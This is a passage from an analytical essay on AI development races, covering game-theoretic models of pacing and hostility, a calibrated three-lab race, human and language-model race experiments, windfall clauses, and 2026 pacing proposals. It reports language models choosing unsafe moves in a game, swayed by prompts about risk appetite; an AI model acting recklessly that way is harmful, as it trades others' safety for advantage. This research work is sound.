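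A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival cannot erase, because neither can go faster than full speed. The longest lag at which firms will keep pacing depends on the hazard. The next table uses a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can keep pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
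| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.8, a cheater that goes unnoticed for 0.35 units of time builds a lead of 0.175. This lead keeps its profit 19 percent above what it would earn in a level race for as long as both firms survive. With a longer detection lag, the extra profit is enough to outweigh the danger of starting a race.

The tolerable delay is much shorter than in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms could stop even if the average delay was 15 times the average time to disaster. Here, the limit is about a quarter of the average time to disaster. One reason is that keeping pace is worth only 12 percent more than racing in this example, so a small secret lead is enough to undo restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, a joint stop was worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

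Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress, since this would shorten the lag. They name METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Their assumption that hidden systems are harmless is doubtful, though. The METR report they cite to support the distinction between internal and deployed systems is about the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. If internal systems can cause a disaster, a firm may face danger from a race it doesn't know about.

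### When does stronger profit rivalry favour restraint?

In the constant-hazard example from *Racing to Ruin*, a larger b makes it easier to stop because an endless race becomes worse for both firms, giving each more reason to end it. Raising b from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the longest tolerable delay from 15 to 20 units. With an average delay of two units, raising b from 0.25 to 0.4 lowers one trust threshold from 8.7 to 6.8 percent and the other from 17.4 to 14.3 percent.

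In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing requires an effective hazard of at least (1 − g)(a − b). A larger b lowers this minimum, which favours pacing if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. A larger b can make pacing possible, but it cannot remove racing as an equilibrium, because the upper cutoff, (1 − g)a, does not depend on b.

If the danger increases with distance from the threshold, b also changes the effective hazard, which is an average of the dangers firms would meet during a race. Later dangers count for less in this average if less profit remains for them to destroy. A larger b slows the growth of profits in a joint race, so the later, more dangerous stages get less weight. The race then looks safer to the firms, although the chance of disaster at each moment does not change.

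The next table shows both cases for a = 2, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. In every row, racing is an equilibrium up to an effective hazard of 1. In the last column, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold.

| b | Effective hazard needed for pacing | Constant hazard of 0.8 | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Racing only | Pacing only (effective hazard 1.07) |
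| 1 | 0.5 | Both | Both (0.90) |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | Both | Both (0.77) |

Raising b from 0.2 to 1 makes pacing possible when the hazard is constant, but makes racing possible when the hazard rises with distance. If firms are more patient, the increase in b can also rule out pacing under the rising hazard. For example, with a discount rate of 2.2, g = 0.9 and a hazard of 1.35 times the distance, two firms can keep pace if b is 0.2 but not if b is 1.

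Stronger rivalry therefore favours restraint most clearly when the danger jumps at the threshold and rises little beyond it. It may discourage restraint if going slightly past the threshold is nearly harmless but going far past it is deadly.

These comparisons also hold the value of a fixed, which may be unrealistic. When customers switch to whichever firm has the better technology, each firm gains more from its own progress and loses more from its rival's. Raising a and b by the same amount leaves the lower cutoff unchanged and raises the upper one. With g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 1.2, racing is not an equilibrium if a = 2 and b = 1, but it is if a = 3 and b = 2. Competition in this more ordinary sense makes a race more likely, as the struggle for market share did in *Racing to Ruin*.

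Raising e has a different effect from raising b alone, because a player can avoid a rival's victory by winning first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model nobody wins, so a firm can reduce the harm from its rival's progress only if slowing down leads the rival to slow down too.

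## What do calibrations and experiments show about rivalry?

Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, so they show the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to estimate sizes by calibrating a model, choosing its parameters to reproduce a few stated targets. Other researchers have tested how people and AI systems behave in a simple race.

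### Three laboratories in a calibrated race

Gan models three laboratories racing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its compute, which it chooses at the start, to making its systems more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the labs choose.

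A disaster at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth 3B. Winning is therefore worth 4B, losing B and disaster 0, so e is 0.75. The logistic contest success function gives each lab's chance of winning based on when the labs finish. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that finished a year before both rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time.

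The racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of disaster. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same capability-research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule they would spend 0.06 percent on capability research, take 69 months and face a risk of 5.8 percent. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 percent.

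### Separating the contest from the shared danger

At the racing speed, one more month of delay by all three labs would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points and raise their chance of avoiding disaster from 25 to about 27 percent. All three would be better off waiting, because earning their profits slightly later would cost them only 0.25 percent of their expected payoff.

A lab that waits alone reduces the total hazard by a third as much, or 2.75 points, which raises its own expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. It loses 0.25 percent because its profits come later and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. These losses cancel the gain, so it has no reason to slow down. The hazard externality is the 2.75 percent that each of its rivals would also have gained.

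Gan removes the contest and the externality separately to see how much each contributes. A lottery replaces the contest, awarding the prize regardless of who finishes first. To remove the externality, Gan has each lab count the industry's full loss from the danger that lab adds. The second column of the table shows how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept the delay.

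| | Reduction needed per month | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (the race) | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Removing both forces lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

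The order of removal matters because the two effects multiply. The contest raises what a lab gains by finishing a month earlier from 0.25 to 2.75 percent. The externality triples the danger a lab will accept for any given gain, and 3 × 2.75 is about 8.3. Removing either effect eliminates most of that product, so whichever is removed first is credited with most of the reduction.

### How much of this is assumed?

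The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the calibration, and only the results for the other three cases are outputs of the model. The inputs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating the speed of AI development. The project described itself as "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and gave the numbers "for the sake of example".

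Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses the contest's sensitivity so that this split is an equilibrium. The contest therefore accounts for all the speed that discounting and the externality do not explain. The amount left over depends heavily on the 75 percent figure, as a second calibration at 25 percent shows.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
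|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's part of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |
| Effect of a one-year lead on a lab's odds | × 2.5 | × 1.12 |

The last row follows from the fitted values. When speed is less dangerous, labs need less encouragement to race, so the same assumed speed implies a much weaker contest. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no contest fits, because discounting and the externality alone would make the labs go faster than assumed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although they asked about AI in general, not a full-speed takeoff.

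The benefit of delay is another assumption. In the AI Futures Project's example, a regulatory regime lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan applies this reduction to a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, which implies that an extra year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research had no effect, even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

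The common rule also benefits from the steady growth of compute, which increases almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. Without that growth, labs could not finish while using 0.06 percent of their compute for research. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate if a rule stopped them from using the chips to build better systems.

### Hostility in the calibrated race

Gan does not use a hostility parameter e, but varying the prize while holding everything else fixed has the same effect as varying e. A prize of B corresponds to e = 0.5, and a prize of 9B corresponds to e = 0.9.

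| Hostility | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of disaster in the race |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 8.4% | 49% |
| e = 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| e = 0.9 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

Under the common rule, the risk is 5.8 percent in every row, because one of the labs always wins the prize. Lowering e to 0.5 therefore closes a little more than a third of the gap between racing and the common rule. Halving the sensitivity of the contest has exactly the same effect as lowering e from 0.75 to 0.5.

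The calibration therefore cannot measure how hostile real labs are. If e were 0.5 and a one-year lead multiplied a lab's odds by 6 instead of 2.5, the labs would race at the same speed as in the baseline.

The model also gives a rough estimate of risk compensation. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs did not react, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement and leaves the risk at 66 percent.

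### A race game for people

The experiments build on the game in *To regulate or not*, where players race over many rounds and can move faster by skipping safety precautions, at the risk of a setback. The model is evolutionary, so players tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than calculate an equilibrium.

In a short race where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, players would all be better off working safely if the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But copying one another leads them to work unsafely until the risk reaches 78 percent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe work is less common when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

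Fernández Domingos and Han adapted the game for an online experiment. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338; most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move of one step and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw each other's choice.

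A Safe move earned 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 and 2 points respectively, which was 1.4 more in each case. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The loser kept its points and never faced a setback, however many Unsafe moves it had made.

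### Did people respond to the danger?

If players must choose one move for the whole race, the payoffs determine how sure a player must be that its rival will play Safe for Safe to be the better choice. The table compares this threshold with what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Confidence needed to play Safe | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None is enough | 64% |
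| 60% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 3% | 56% |

Raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent should have made Safe a far easier choice, but it made no difference to how people played. In the riskiest treatment, a winner who played Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting data: that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

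The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing how people played. Its higher rate of Unsafe moves is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, and is not significant in an analysis that accounts for participants' backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of participants in that treatment and 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment.

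Fernández Domingos and Han fitted their evolutionary model to these results. When players strongly favour strategies that earn more, the model predicts Unsafe moves 99 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 and 2 percent at 90. It comes close to the data only if players barely respond to earnings and often switch strategies at random, so the fit is weak evidence that people were following the incentives of the race.

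### Did falling behind make people reckless?

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. Most clearly, people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. In a simple version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe move in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later, though this effect was smaller and less certain.

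Part of the response to the rival may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In the fullest version of the main analysis, if a player's last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the player's odds of playing Unsafe next by 1.8. When the researchers accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

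The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is based on a weaker result. The effect of a player's position in the race depended on what both players had just done. The next table, calculated from the fullest analysis, shows how being one step further behind changed a player's odds of playing Unsafe.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of being one step further behind |
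|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | × 1.34 |
| Safe | Unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | × 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | × 0.81 |

Falling behind is clearly associated with more Unsafe play only when both players have just played Safe. In that situation, the odds of playing Unsafe are 1.34 times as high, which would raise an even chance to 57 percent. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis excludes players' opening moves. A simpler analysis that averages over the four combinations of previous moves finds no clear effect of position.

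The rules also give laggards a reason to play Unsafe other than catching up. A player who expects to lose earns an extra 1.4 points from each Unsafe move and has no setback to fear, whereas a player who expects to win risks the whole prize. The laggard in the theoretical models also has less to lose than the leader. But that laggard risks a disaster whenever it deploys, even if the technology then fails to win the race, while in the experiment a player who played Unsafe and still lost the race faced no penalty.

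### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

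The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The following table shows the share of Unsafe moves for five of them, based on ten races at each risk level.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

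The three Gemini models played Unsafe less often as the risk rose, as the theory predicts, while the two GPT models hardly reacted. Claude Opus 5 reacted most strongly, playing Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent.

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but very different behaviour can produce similar averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four styles of play, and even the two rarest styles each had about 6 percent of the players. GPT-5-nano played almost entirely in one cautious style, and most models hardly used at least one of the four. A simulated race between copies of one model could therefore lack the mixture of cautious and reckless players that a real race might contain.

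The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised its share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which looks like the effect of falling behind. When its instructions favoured risk, the pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because Unsafe moves are faster, so a company that already tends to play Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. The human data have the same problem because the experimenters did not assign positions at random.

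It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues reported a comprehension test only for an eighth, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs.

### Did any experiment vary hostility?

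Losing was equally bad in all three treatments of the human experiment. In a race of average length, a player earns 9 points from the rounds if both players are always Safe and 18 if both are always Unsafe, and winning adds 100. Since a player who has a setback loses everything, e is between about 0.85 and 0.92 whatever the maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but all their participants played under the same pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether reducing it would help.

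Pham and colleagues came closer to varying hostility. They describe instructions that present rival companies as doing better either through mutual restraint or only at each other's expense, but they report no results for these instructions. The models reacted strongly to the instructions about risk, which suggests that any effect might come more from the models following the prompt than from their responding to the payoffs.

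The experiments also leave out shared disasters, since a setback harms only the player who took the risk. Sharing the setback might not change much by itself. A supplement to *To regulate or not* models setbacks that also destroy the careful rival's earnings, and finds little difference in short races. A careful player who loses to a reckless one has already missed the prize, so a disaster has little left to destroy. In long races, where players earn most of their income along the way, sharing the setback made unsafe work slightly more common.

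An experiment on hostility would therefore have to give the loser a payoff worth protecting. If the runner-up in the human experiment received 50 points, e would fall below 0.5. If a setback also wiped out both players' earnings, the researchers could compare how people play when second place is worth having and when it is worth almost nothing.

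## Which ways of reducing rivalry make deployment safer, and when do they fail?

The most direct way to make a race less hostile is to give the loser part of the prize. Suppose there are two firms, neither knows its own or its rival's capability, m = 1 and e = 0.8. If the winner must give the loser 0.2, winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth 0.4. Hostility then falls from 0.8 to (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5, which is just low enough for both firms to take every precaution.

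| | No payment | Winner pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning safely | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value of losing safely | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hostility | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Overall disaster risk | 37.5% | 0 |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.125 | 0.4 |

The payment leaves even the winner better off, because a guaranteed 0.8 is worth more than a 62.5 percent chance of 1. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the same payment helps less, lowering the average risk from 59 to 42 percent.

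### The windfall clause

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give much of any enormous profit to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner donates a share τ (tau) of the prize. A second number, w, places the donation on the same scale as e, so donating the whole prize is worth 1 − w to every firm. Hostility becomes

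e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If e = 0.8, τ = 0.5 and w = 0.4, winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth 0.4, the same as with the direct payment. Hostility falls because a firm values a donation equally whoever makes it, so the firms compete only for the part of the prize that the winner keeps.

If the winner donates everything, e is zero and nobody has a reason to cut safety. Each of the two firms in the table expects 0.375 from the race without a payment, so both would agree to give away the whole prize if they valued the donation at more than that.

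In a more dangerous race, a firm is willing to donate to a cause it values less. With five firms, public capabilities, m = 2 and e = 0.5, a firm expects about 0.33 from racing, so it would rather donate everything to a cause it valued at 0.4, even though it values a rival's safe victory at 0.5.

These calculations compare a clause that every firm has signed with no clause at all. A firm might prefer not to sign if the others do, since it would benefit from their caution anyway. The paper's solution is a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, although any one firm can then block it by refusing.

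### Will the winner pay?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* predicts that firms will keep supporting the clause after they learn who is ahead, because a pledge can still raise the leader's expected payoff. Suppose that e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so the highest safety level it can choose and still win is 0.4. If w = 0.4, pledging 71 percent of the prize would let it take every precaution and still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.71.

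A leader that is ahead by more than e is an exception. It can already win with every precaution in place, so the clause only costs it money. With two firms, m = 1 and e = 0.5, the leader has a one-in-four chance of being in this position.

Any firm is tempted to break its promise once it has won, because the danger has passed and it gains nothing by paying. The paper acknowledges that a winner might even be able to obstruct the courts. Doubts about payment also matter during the race. If the firms in the table think there is only an even chance that anyone could enforce the payment of 0.2, e falls to 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the risk is still 25 percent.

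### Why money does little against fear

A payment makes losing better only if the loser cares about the money. If a government's e is 0.8 because it expects its rival to dominate it with the technology, it may place almost no value on a share of the profits.

Suppose the winner still gives up 0.2 but the loser gains nothing. Winning is then worth 0.8 and losing is still worth 0.2, so e is 0.75 and the risk falls only from 37.5 to 33 percent. Neither side would sign such an agreement, because the lost value outweighs the benefit of the extra safety and each side's expected payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.333.

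A government that fears the winner needs limits on what the winner can do. A security guarantee that raised the value of losing from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower e to 0.5 without any payment. But a technology that gave its owner overwhelming power would also make the guarantee easier to break.

### Mergers and joint projects

A merger removes the contest between the merging firms. In the original two-firm example, a merged firm would earn both prizes, a total of $140 million, whichever version it deployed first. Skipping the year of tests would gain it nothing, and the one-in-ten chance of disaster would cost it an expected $14 million.

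The merged firm has stopped racing, but it still ignores harm to everyone else. Suppose a disaster would cost outsiders $1 billion, so that skipping the tests adds $100 million to their expected losses. The merged firm will still skip the tests if they cost more than $14 million, because it counts only its own expected losses, which are less than an eighth of the total.

Gan notes that the best rule for three laboratories together may not be best for society, because it leaves out consumers and any losses that fall on others. A joint project between governments has the same limitation, since it may ignore non-member countries.

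If a merger leaves some competitors outside, its effect on risk depends on which firms merge. Suppose three firms have publicly known capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and e = 0.5. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's lead of 0.3 allows it a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40 percent. If the two laggards merge and reach a capability of 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If the leader instead buys the second firm and gains no capability from it, its lead over the remaining firm is 0.4 and the risk falls to 20 percent.

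Reducing the number of rivals from three to two can also make a mild race slightly riskier, as in Polborn's model. Less fragmented industries do better in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but the researchers claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

### Trading technology for restraint

Competitors that will not merge may still agree to a trade. Stafford and Trager model a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Their example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to pursue them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They attribute this restraint partly to the treaty and partly to other causes, such as the protection of nuclear-armed allies.

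Cash would be simpler than sharing technology, but it leaves one side able to break the deal. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal.

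A simplified version of the bargain shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose that e = 0.6, that a race carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, and that the risk disappears if the laggard withdraws. Withdrawing is then worth 0.4 to the laggard, and racing is worth 0.32 + 0.48q, where q is its chance of winning. A laggard with less than a one-in-six chance of winning would withdraw without compensation, but one with an even chance would need a gift worth 0.16. If the gap is too small, the leader may have nothing valuable enough to share.

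Now suppose racing also produces lesser discoveries worth 0.1 to the laggard. Even a laggard with no chance of winning would then stop only if it received something in return. But a leader that is far ahead may see little reason to offer anything, because the laggard cannot catch up in time to threaten it. Stafford and Trager find that when the lesser discoveries and the final prize are both valuable enough, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. When the lesser discoveries are worth little, the rivals can avoid a race even if the gap is large, because a laggard that is far behind has little reason to compete.

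The pact does not require perfect monitoring. A leader could hide some of its discoveries, but it could not sell products based on them without revealing what it knew.

Sharing the wrong technology could still make a race more dangerous. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty worry that civilian assistance has helped to spread weapons technology. In Stafford and colleagues' model of early deployment, a laggard with no hope of winning waits, while one with slightly better prospects may gamble on deploying early. A pact that gave a hopeless laggard useful knowledge and then collapsed could therefore leave a more dangerous race than the one it was meant to prevent.

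### Publishing every discovery

Gan considers a more extreme form of sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. All the laboratories then advance together and reach the end of the takeoff period on the same date. This removes the contest, because no laboratory can improve its chance of winning by working faster.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. With publication, a laboratory's research advances all three laboratories, but each by only a third as much. Its benefit from arriving earlier shrinks to a third, matching its share of the danger, so it makes the same trade-off that a rule chosen for all three would require. In Gan's calibration, the risk of disaster falls from 75 to 5.8 percent.

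This result holds only if laboratories publish everything immediately. If they published their findings six months late, one of them could build a six-month lead, which would multiply its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. They could also keep their most valuable research private. Publication would also help foreign competitors, an effect Gan leaves out of the model.

Publishing a discovery lets rivals catch up at once, but revealing only how advanced a laboratory is may prompt a rival that learns it is behind to hurry. Publishing how much a laboratory spends on safety does neither, so the laboratories still compete.

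### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

A laboratory could also slow down alone. The next table gives Gan's results when one of the three laboratories limits the share of its compute that it spends on capability research. If none of them sets a limit, each spends 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' response | Risk if one laboratory adopts the limit | Risk if all three adopt it |
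|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When only one of the three laboratories limits itself, the reduction in danger is 27 to 30 percent of what it would be if the same limit bound all three. Most of the danger remains because the other two are still racing, though somewhat more slowly.

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win, which gives them more to protect but can also increase what they gain from going a little faster. For a small slowdown by one of three equal laboratories, Gan's formula implies that the rivals slow down too if e is above 0.75 and speed up if it is below. In the calibrated race, e is exactly 0.75, so a very small slowdown would not change the rivals' speed.

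Reducing hostility and setting a good example can therefore work against each other. A less hostile race is safer overall, but if one laboratory shows modest restraint in such a race, it may encourage its rivals to hurry.

A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the 0.06 percent limit would not last in this model either, because each could raise its own expected payoff by going faster.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

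In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh report that leaders of several competing companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon expressed support.

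Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately but made the speed limits depend on coordination with other companies. This division is sensible given Gan's results for a laboratory that slows down alone. A company can admit evaluators without giving up its place in the race, and doing so prepares for limits that other companies could trust.

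The agreement that followed left out the speed limits. On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Gan, who quotes the accord's text, lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended
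- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

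In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could reduce the risk by making laboratories do more safety work. If audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute and nothing else changed, Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But the laboratories would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, so the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

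The model probably overstates the laboratories' response. Spending 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on capability leaves none for customers, but the model ignores current revenue, so the laboratories lose nothing by doing this. It also leaves out whether audits would catch dangerous systems before a company used them. An audit that stopped even one such system could be worth more than Gan's figures suggest.

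The accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law later. This would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would include pacing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposed a complete stop, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

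### Do speed limits protect incumbents?

Companies that ask for limits on their own industry may have motives other than safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

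Gan's common rule would benefit the laboratories, whose joint payoff more than triples compared with the race. They gain because they are much more likely to survive, not because of higher prices, which the model does not include. A rule can therefore be good for incumbents and still make everyone safer. But a model without prices or new entrants cannot rule out that the same companies would also use their meetings to limit competition.

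The design of a limit affects who benefits. If every company must advance at the same speed, the leader keeps its lead, so it might prefer this kind of limit. Its rivals might prefer a common ceiling on capability that holds until going further is safe, because they can catch up while the leader waits.

Competition law is another obstacle. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise antitrust concerns. Amodei expects that some kinds of coordination will need government support. Gan suggests treating agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. Karpf's objection would still apply if the companies wrote the limits themselves, so it matters whether someone independent sets and enforces them.

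### Why a real reduction in rivalry may not be enough

A measure can reduce hostility without changing what anyone does. In the two-firm game where rushing carries a 20 percent risk, both firms rush if hostility, e, is above 0.4. If e starts at 0.6 and the winner pays the loser 0.1, e falls to 0.44 and both still rush. If the winner pays 0.15, e falls to 0.35 and both can stay safe, but each must be at least 86 percent sure that the other will.

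When firms can choose any level of safety, a payment too small to eliminate the risk usually still lowers it a little. If m were 0.2 instead of 1, the payment of 0.2 in the first example would lower the risk only from 87.5 to 80 percent, and the winner would have to hand over about 0.37 to eliminate it.

An agreement may also leave out the most eager player, who determines how much restraint is possible in Polborn's model. If nine of ten players agree to share the prize and the most eager one refuses, the lowest risk they can sustain does not change. An agreement among companies in democratic countries would have a similar weakness if a determined competitor elsewhere kept racing. The missing player need not be the leader, since a laggard can cause a disaster even with no realistic chance of winning.

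Cheating is especially tempting when everyone else complies. Suppose Gan's three laboratories agree to the common rule, under which they would finish in 69 months, but one secretly spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research and finishes in 18. If the others never noticed, then by Gan's formulas it would have about a 96 percent chance of the prize, provided no disaster happened first. The overall risk of disaster would rise from 5.8 percent to about 40 percent, but the cheater's expected payoff would still be about 40 percent higher than if it complied.

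Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to expose this kind of cheating, and Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals can sustain restraint more easily when they learn of each other's progress sooner. But evaluators can expose cheating only at companies that let them in, and only if they can see research that has not yet become a product. A windfall clause needs less inspection during the race, since everyone will eventually see who has made an enormous profit, but someone must then be able to make the winner pay.
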